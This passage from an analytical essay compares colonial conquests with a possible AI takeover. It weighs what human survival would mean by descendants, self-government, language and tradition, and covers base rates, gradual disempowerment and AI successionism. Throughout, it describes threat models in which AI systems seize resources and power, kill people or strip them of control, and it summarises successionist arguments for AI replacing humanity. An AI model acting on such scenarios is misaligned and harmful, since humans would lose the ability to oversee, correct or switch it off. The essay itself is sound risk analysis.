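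7. Which verdicts would the people concerned dispute? *Nature* once called the Taíno extinct and, after angry comments from readers, issued a correction, as Khan, in *The perils of human genomics*, recounts. If changing one such verdict overturns the conclusion, the author needs more cases.

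## What human survival under AI would mean on each measure

For his final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too. Kokotajlo, who used the conquest as a precedent for an AI takeover, draws on the allies' role to suggest that one group of humans with AI advisers might defeat the rest, rather than humans fighting robots. By the end, the advisers might be the real rulers.

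Some readers of this history deny that the Spanish conquered Mexico in 1521. They argue that Cortés helped topple a fairly new and unpopular empire, that most people in the region stayed outside effective Spanish control for a long time, and that only hindsight makes 1521 look like a conquest. One reply is that a country is conquered once resistance can no longer work. If nobody could have driven the Spanish out after 1521, Mexico had lost by then, even if officials took another century to reach some villages. The first view judges conquest by who ran daily life, and the second by who could still decide the country's future. By the second standard, an AI takeover could be over before most people noticed any change.

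A later essay, *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, cites the British colonisation of Australia as one precedent for the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It suggests that such a system could gradually take over key resources and institutions until human interests counted for as little in politics as Indigenous interests did in the colonial empires. This claim is about control, so it would hold even if every Aboriginal people of 1788 had living descendants.

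Aboriginal Australians, Māori and Nahuatl speakers are still here, and seven of the eight peoples scored earlier have living members. If survival means having living descendants, an optimist can fairly argue from this history that humanity would probably survive AI too. But by that measure a people can survive the death of most of its members. Australia's Indigenous population fell by an estimated 93% after colonisation, and a fall of that size today would leave about 580 million of the world's 8.3 billion people. The history is therefore a reason to expect that some humans would live, but we can infer little from it about how many, and nothing about who would govern them or what they would teach their children.

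### Base rates without colonised peoples

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to quantify historical comparisons of this kind. He collected reference classes, sets of past cases that the arrival of superhuman AI might belong to, and worked out a base rate for each. His averages were roughly 0.03% to 4% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070, and roughly 16% to 26% for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would control. He concluded that AI is likely to take much more control than the odds of extinction suggest.

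None of his classes contains a colonised people. The table gives his weighted averages over fifty years.

| Reference class | Extinction | Control of resources |
|---|---|---|
| A new and more capable species appears | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems to date | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.3% | – |
| Known threats such as asteroids | 0.005% | – |
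| Governments and corporations | – | 20% |

The gap between extinction and control depends heavily on which classes are averaged. Asteroids lower the extinction figure, and governments and corporations raise the control figure. There is no gap in the first row, the closest to colonial contact.

The control column also mixes two kinds of number. Some entries are shares of resources, but the entry for inventions is the chance that an invention transforms society, which Freitas-Groff admits is quite different. Humans could still be in charge if an AI were certain to hold a fifth of the world's wealth, which is different from a one-in-five chance that it holds everything.

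A forecaster who added colonised peoples as a new reference class would first have to choose a measure of survival. Among the eight peoples scored earlier, the loss rate ranges from one in eight when survival is measured by descendants to five in eight when it is measured by language. The forecaster would face the same choice with a larger and better sample, and choosing descendants would give the most optimistic forecast.

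### Would a takeover leave anyone alive?

People who expect AI systems to seize power disagree about how many humans would live through it. An AI might kill people to win, perhaps by releasing a virus before they could shut it down. It might instead kill them as a side effect, by building factories and power plants until the planet was too hot to live on. Or it might have some purpose for the Earth that leaves no room for people, though this seems less likely than the other two.

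The main argument that many people would live is that AIs would give up very little by sparing them. If AIs went on to use the resources of other stars, leaving humans one planet would mean giving up less than a billionth of what they could reach. Even a faint concern for people might then be enough for AIs to spare them.

AIs with a weak preference for human survival might not devote even a small share of their resources to it. Someone who likes coffee a little but tea much more may always choose tea. The argument that keeping humans alive would take few resources also applies only once the AIs are secure, not during the takeover, when humans would be most dangerous to them.

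Military coups are a more hopeful comparison, because plotters usually kill only a small part of the population. But plotters mostly want a country to govern, with people who work and pay taxes. An AI that could run its own mines and factories would not have this reason to spare people.

The Beothuk show that a people can die out without a dramatic takeover. Many of them starved after settlers occupied their coast. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe an economic version in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy, the price of necessities rises, and markets stop supplying goods that only humans want. Entertainment might stay cheap while food became expensive. They call this "absolute disempowerment" and think it could end in extinction even if no AI planned an attack.

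It is also unclear who would count as alive. An AI might scan people's brains and run the copies as software, or keep them in storage. People would disagree about whether that was survival or death. Until now every descendant has had a body, so the descendant measure has no rule for such cases.

### Survivors without control

In this debate, disempowerment means that humans stay alive but lose control of their future to AI systems. The short essay *Levels of Doom* says people often confuse this with extinction or, if they already feel fairly powerless and don't mind, with a good future. It points out that many arguments for expecting extinction would still support expecting disempowerment if AIs cared just enough to keep some people alive. Showing that some people would survive therefore doesn't answer someone who thinks disempowerment is nearly as bad as extinction.

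The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, divides the idea further. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation takes away their ability to build a good life, for example by depriving them of food, shelter or friends. Disenfranchisement means that humans as a species no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, for example if they had pleasant homes and good doctors but no say in those decisions.

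Whether AI would go that far depends partly on its goals. A stock-trading system told to make as much money as possible, with no time limit, would have a reason to reshape the world, but a system asked for advice on one trade in the next minute would not. Bales leaves open which kind developers will build, and thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful.

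The current self-government measure would not detect disenfranchisement. The Navajo Nation passes although it has no control over American foreign policy. Suppose AIs ran the world economy and left towns to human councils, which set school hours and settled local disputes. Humanity would pass on much the same terms as the Navajo. It would be worse off in one respect, because Navajo citizens can vote in American elections and humans would have no equivalent vote. A test for humanity should therefore measure whether people could still change course, for instance by switching the AIs off.

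Some people in the industry now treat disempowerment as an acceptable outcome. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone permanently. He said he would not have chosen this, but it was much better than everyone dying. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) says that the scenario document "AI 2040", which Kokotajlo co-wrote, describes a good future in which people willingly hand over all power to trustworthy AIs. Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, objects that supporters haven't thought through how the transition would go when almost nobody wants it.

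Torres claims that almost nobody wants it without citing a survey, but there is some evidence. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI enthusiasts describe. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Americans do not find them desirable.

A vote for AI rule would be an act of self-government, and possibly the last one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts such a vote among the ways humanity could lose control, because an ideology might persuade people to stop setting their own goals. In New Zealand, many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown, but the English text ceded far more sovereignty than the Māori text, as *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* notes. Voters who handed power to an AI might also misunderstand the terms, and they would have no later election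 to correct the mistake.

### What would happen to human ways of life

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the risk to culture comes from a change in how ideas spread. Until now, every recipe, song and creed has needed people to pass it on. Useful practices tended to last because they helped the people who had them, while a belief that ruined a community often disappeared with it. This limited how harmful a culture could become, but the limit weakens if AIs can write the songs, choose who hears them and make up part of the audience.

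An early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text went into the training data of later models. Other companies' systems would then adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread through machines at least as much as through people.

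The paper uses the Indigenous peoples of North America to illustrate the milder outcome, in which human culture flourishes but counts for less. Their artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, and tribes are in closer touch with one another, yet their cultures are marginal within the United States and Canada. This description is reasonable for the arts, but it leaves out Indigenous languages, which are still losing speakers in both countries. Measuring human survival under AI by art alone would miss the same kind of loss.

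The Point goes further and applies Lear's account of the Crow to everyone, using merit as an example. People praise a student's essay or a colleague's code partly because somebody did the work, and AI makes it easy to pass off a machine's work as one's own. The magazine argues that if children grow up with machines offering to do every task, insisting on doing one's own work may come to look like using a typewriter. "Merit" would then be hard to understand, as counting coups was on the reservation. The magazine says the same of authenticity, because a couple might no longer be able to explain why it matters who wrote a love letter.

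The concept of merit could disappear, but the evidence so far suggests that it is under strain. Teachers who complain about cheating still know what merit is. Computers have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, yet people still play, admire champions and punish anyone who secretly consults a computer. The Crow elders who recognised Joe Medicine Crow's deeds in Germany likewise had no trouble applying an old standard in a new setting. A better sign that the concept had been lost would be a generation of students who could not understand why teachers objected to cheating.

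Researchers have begun to measure smaller effects on language. Kobak and colleagues (2025) searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for sudden rises in words that chatbots favour, and estimated that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. Yakura and colleagues found that people giving academic talks on YouTube used words such as "delve" more often after ChatGPT came out, though some may have been reading scripts it had helped to write. In an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), Indians who accepted an AI assistant's suggestions wrote more like Americans. This result is the most relevant here because it resembles assimilation, but it comes from 118 people doing short writing tasks, and nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts when people write without the assistant.

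AI's effect on small languages has been argued about more than it has been measured. Bird (2026), in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*, argues that a flood of AI content in dominant languages crowds out local ones and draws people away from local life. Bird adds that 90% of languages outside the most populous ones have no standardised writing, and that there will never be enough data to build reliable models for them. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that Kenneth Wehr, who managed the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, had asked for it to be closed because people who didn't speak the language kept adding faulty machine translations. AI developers often rely on Wikipedia for text in small languages, so such errors can end up in later AI systems.

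The language measure can't show much yet, because a child born when ChatGPT appeared is only four. If Bird is right, surveys of young speakers should show the effect in the 2030s.

### AI heirs

Anyone who argues that culture matters more than descent may have to accept the awkward conclusion that humanity could survive as machines. This might follow if a people can survive a complete change of beliefs so long as it raises its own successors.

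People who welcome this are called AI successionists. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader", comparing humanity to the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

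In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Parents expect their children to outlive them and to do things they can't, and most consider that a success. In Moravec's view, a pattern of thought and knowledge is what matters about us, and it doesn't have to stay in a biological body.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that our biological descendants, like digital ones, will come to hold values we would find strange, just as people in 1400 would find ours strange. Few people regard that as the death of humanity, so it seems inconsistent to treat a change of values as a catastrophe only when the heirs are digital. Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is ordinary hostility to outsiders.

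Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that AI will inevitably succeed humanity. He reasons that no world authority exists that could stop AI everywhere, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time. He thinks people should therefore prepare for succession and take pride in it. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who once shared this view and now rejects it, still finds it compelling that nothing in physics or engineering requires humans to stay superior to machines.

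Patten's test of control over upbringing, which already allows immigrants to count as a people's successors, also strengthens the case for counting AI systems as humanity's successors. People wrote nearly everything the first chatbots learned from and decided which answers to reward. If those systems trained the next ones, and so on, the chain of upbringing might never break, even after the last human had died.

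The test only partly favours the successionists, though. Developers' control over what their systems learn is far from complete. Nobody at Microsoft set out to create Sydney, for example. The people who have that control also come from a handful of cultures. Small peoples such as the Pitjantjatjara don't run large AI companies, and if Bird is right about the data, most of them could never have taught such a system much. AI heirs would at best continue English-speaking, Chinese and a few other large cultures, so for nearly everyone else succession would be another case of assimilation.

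The language measure is less reliable. If an AI spoke every written language, all of them would count as surviving even if no people were left. Guaraní in Paraguay already shows the problem on a smaller scale, since most of its speakers are not Indigenous Guaraní. Appiah's Quebeckers, who would not be satisfied if strangers on a distant island kept their language alive, would probably be no more satisfied if an AI did.

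The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Hanson in a 2024 essay series, *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He takes the charge of prejudice seriously and agrees that being made of silicon is no reason to discount a mind. But one can object to an AI's values, or to its seizing power by force, without objecting to what it is made of. We would also object to a human dictator who killed everyone else. This answers the charge of prejudice well, but it is a weaker objection to heirs who share our values and whom we have freely chosen, which is the kind most successionists say they want.

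*Eigenism* (2026) disputes another argument for succession, the utilitarian claim that a huge population of contented digital minds would contain more wellbeing than the smaller human population it replaced. The paper holds that wellbeing has moral weight only when it is connected to the wellbeing of others, and that individuals matter most when they bring something irreplaceable to a community. It proposes that AIs should have little autonomy until humans have assimilated them. The word "assimilated" is uncomfortable given the history of forced assimilation in boarding schools. If AIs turned out to have interests of their own, requiring them to adopt the majority's ways before they could act freely would need a better defence than colonial governments had for their policies.

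Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks the debate about heirs distracts from a more popular idea. Many technologists who reject succession want to transform themselves by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Torres calls this pro-extinctionist too, because ordinary humans would disappear either way. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, quotes an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether the human race should endure. Thiel said many questions were implicit in that one, then answered yes, and added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

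*Levels of Doom* describes a good future in which ordinary humans live beside such beings. People can become far more capable if they choose, and those who stay as they are keep reasonable resources. Torres considers this implausible because unmodified humans would use up resources and be useless to their superiors. This forecast could be wrong, since powerful societies sometimes leave land to people who are of no economic use to them. But nobody has explained what would enforce the arrangement.

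How some of these futures score depends on the measure:

| Future | Descendants | Self-government | Language | Tradition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs keep some humans in a reserve | Yes | No | A few languages | Partly |
| Humans hand power to kind AIs | Yes | Only if they can take it back | Probably | Probably, with changes |
| People turn themselves into software | Disputed | Yes | Probably | Disputed |
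| AI heirs replace humans | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |

Someone could honestly call any of the four "survival", but only the first three include humans or former humans.

### How far colonial contact resembles AI

Spain needed living people to work in its mines and become Christians. An AI might not need living people, and this is the clearest reason it would be more dangerous to human bodies. Bales thinks AIs would have a motive to control people only within a certain range of ability. Below that range they would be too weak, and above it they would do every job better themselves and have little to fear from us. An AI that passed through that range quickly might never want human workers.

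Human ways of life may be more likely to survive if AIs have no use for human labour. Governments built boarding schools because they wanted Indigenous children to become farmers, servants and citizens, but an AI that doesn't need people to work for it has no reason to ban their languages. The peoples of the Australian deserts kept their languages partly because settlers wanted their land less. However, AIs might want a great deal of land and energy, and in that case having no use for human labour wouldn't be enough to protect people.

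*Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* compares the Māori, who lost most of their land but kept some legal standing, with Aboriginal Australians, whom the British treated as having no claim to theirs. The Māori had adopted firearms, built strong fortifications and had leaders who could negotiate, which made them hard to fight and worth trading with. Humans may hold a similar position now, but they would lose it as AIs learned to do without them.

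The Māori also benefited from a change in British attitudes. Britain settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when the treatment of Aboriginal people had become an embarrassment and a humanitarian movement was strong. Missionaries and officials could recognise the Māori as fellow humans, and some of them objected to how they were treated. *But AI is Different* considers the reverse case, in which humans try to control AIs. It argues that although masters controlled enslaved people for millennia, this is a poor guide to controlling a superintelligence, because enslaved people had limited power and broadly human goals. If AIs lack human feelings, humans can't count on a faction of them taking our side, which worsens our prospects on every measure of survival.

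Because developers train AI systems on human writing, the systems may have picked up some of those feelings, or at least the arguments for acting on them. Colonisers, by contrast, arrived without knowing the stories of the people they colonised. This difference is the best reason to expect AI to do better than Britain did. But the writing also includes the arguments that colonisers used, and knowing a people's language is not the same as caring about them. Familiarity also threatens ways of life. Mandarin took decades to enter Oroqen homes through schools and marriages, while people can use a chatbot at home from the first day.

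Colonisers could also have children with the people they conquered, which is how Taíno ancestry reached modern Puerto Ricans and how Guaraní spread through Paraguay. AIs can't have children with humans, so they rule out one common way that something of a conquered people survived. Languages were also lost through intermarriage, and AIs can't cause that loss either. But AI companions might be worse than intermarriage for both ancestry and language, since a person who prefers one to a human partner may have no children to teach.

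Outsiders have often preserved what a people lost, as missionaries did with Myaamia and Kaurna. Humanity has no outsiders to do this, but it has already recorded itself more thoroughly than any people in history. If humans lived on under AI rule and lost their traditions, their grandchildren would have far more records to work from than Daryl Baldwin did. Those records would be of little use if nobody remained to claim them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps arguments about AI risk, includes the hope that AI missions could carry human knowledge and DNA into space as a time capsule. By Ethnologue's definitions, a language in such a capsule would be extinct rather than dormant, unless the AIs regarded it as their own heritage.

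When the Beothuk died out, other colonised peoples, such as the Mi'kmaq, survived. A survival rate of seven in eight still left seven of every eight peoples. Humanity's encounter with AI may be a single case, so a one-in-eight chance of loss would be a one-in-eight chance of losing everyone at once. The same base rate would then be much worse for humanity than it was for the peoples of the Americas taken together.

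The last and most encouraging difference is that people are building AI themselves and can still delay it, shape it or set conditions on it. The Aztecs did not build Cortés's ships, and even with hindsight it is hard to say what Moctezuma should have done. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, and that making individual AIs obey their designers would not be enough.
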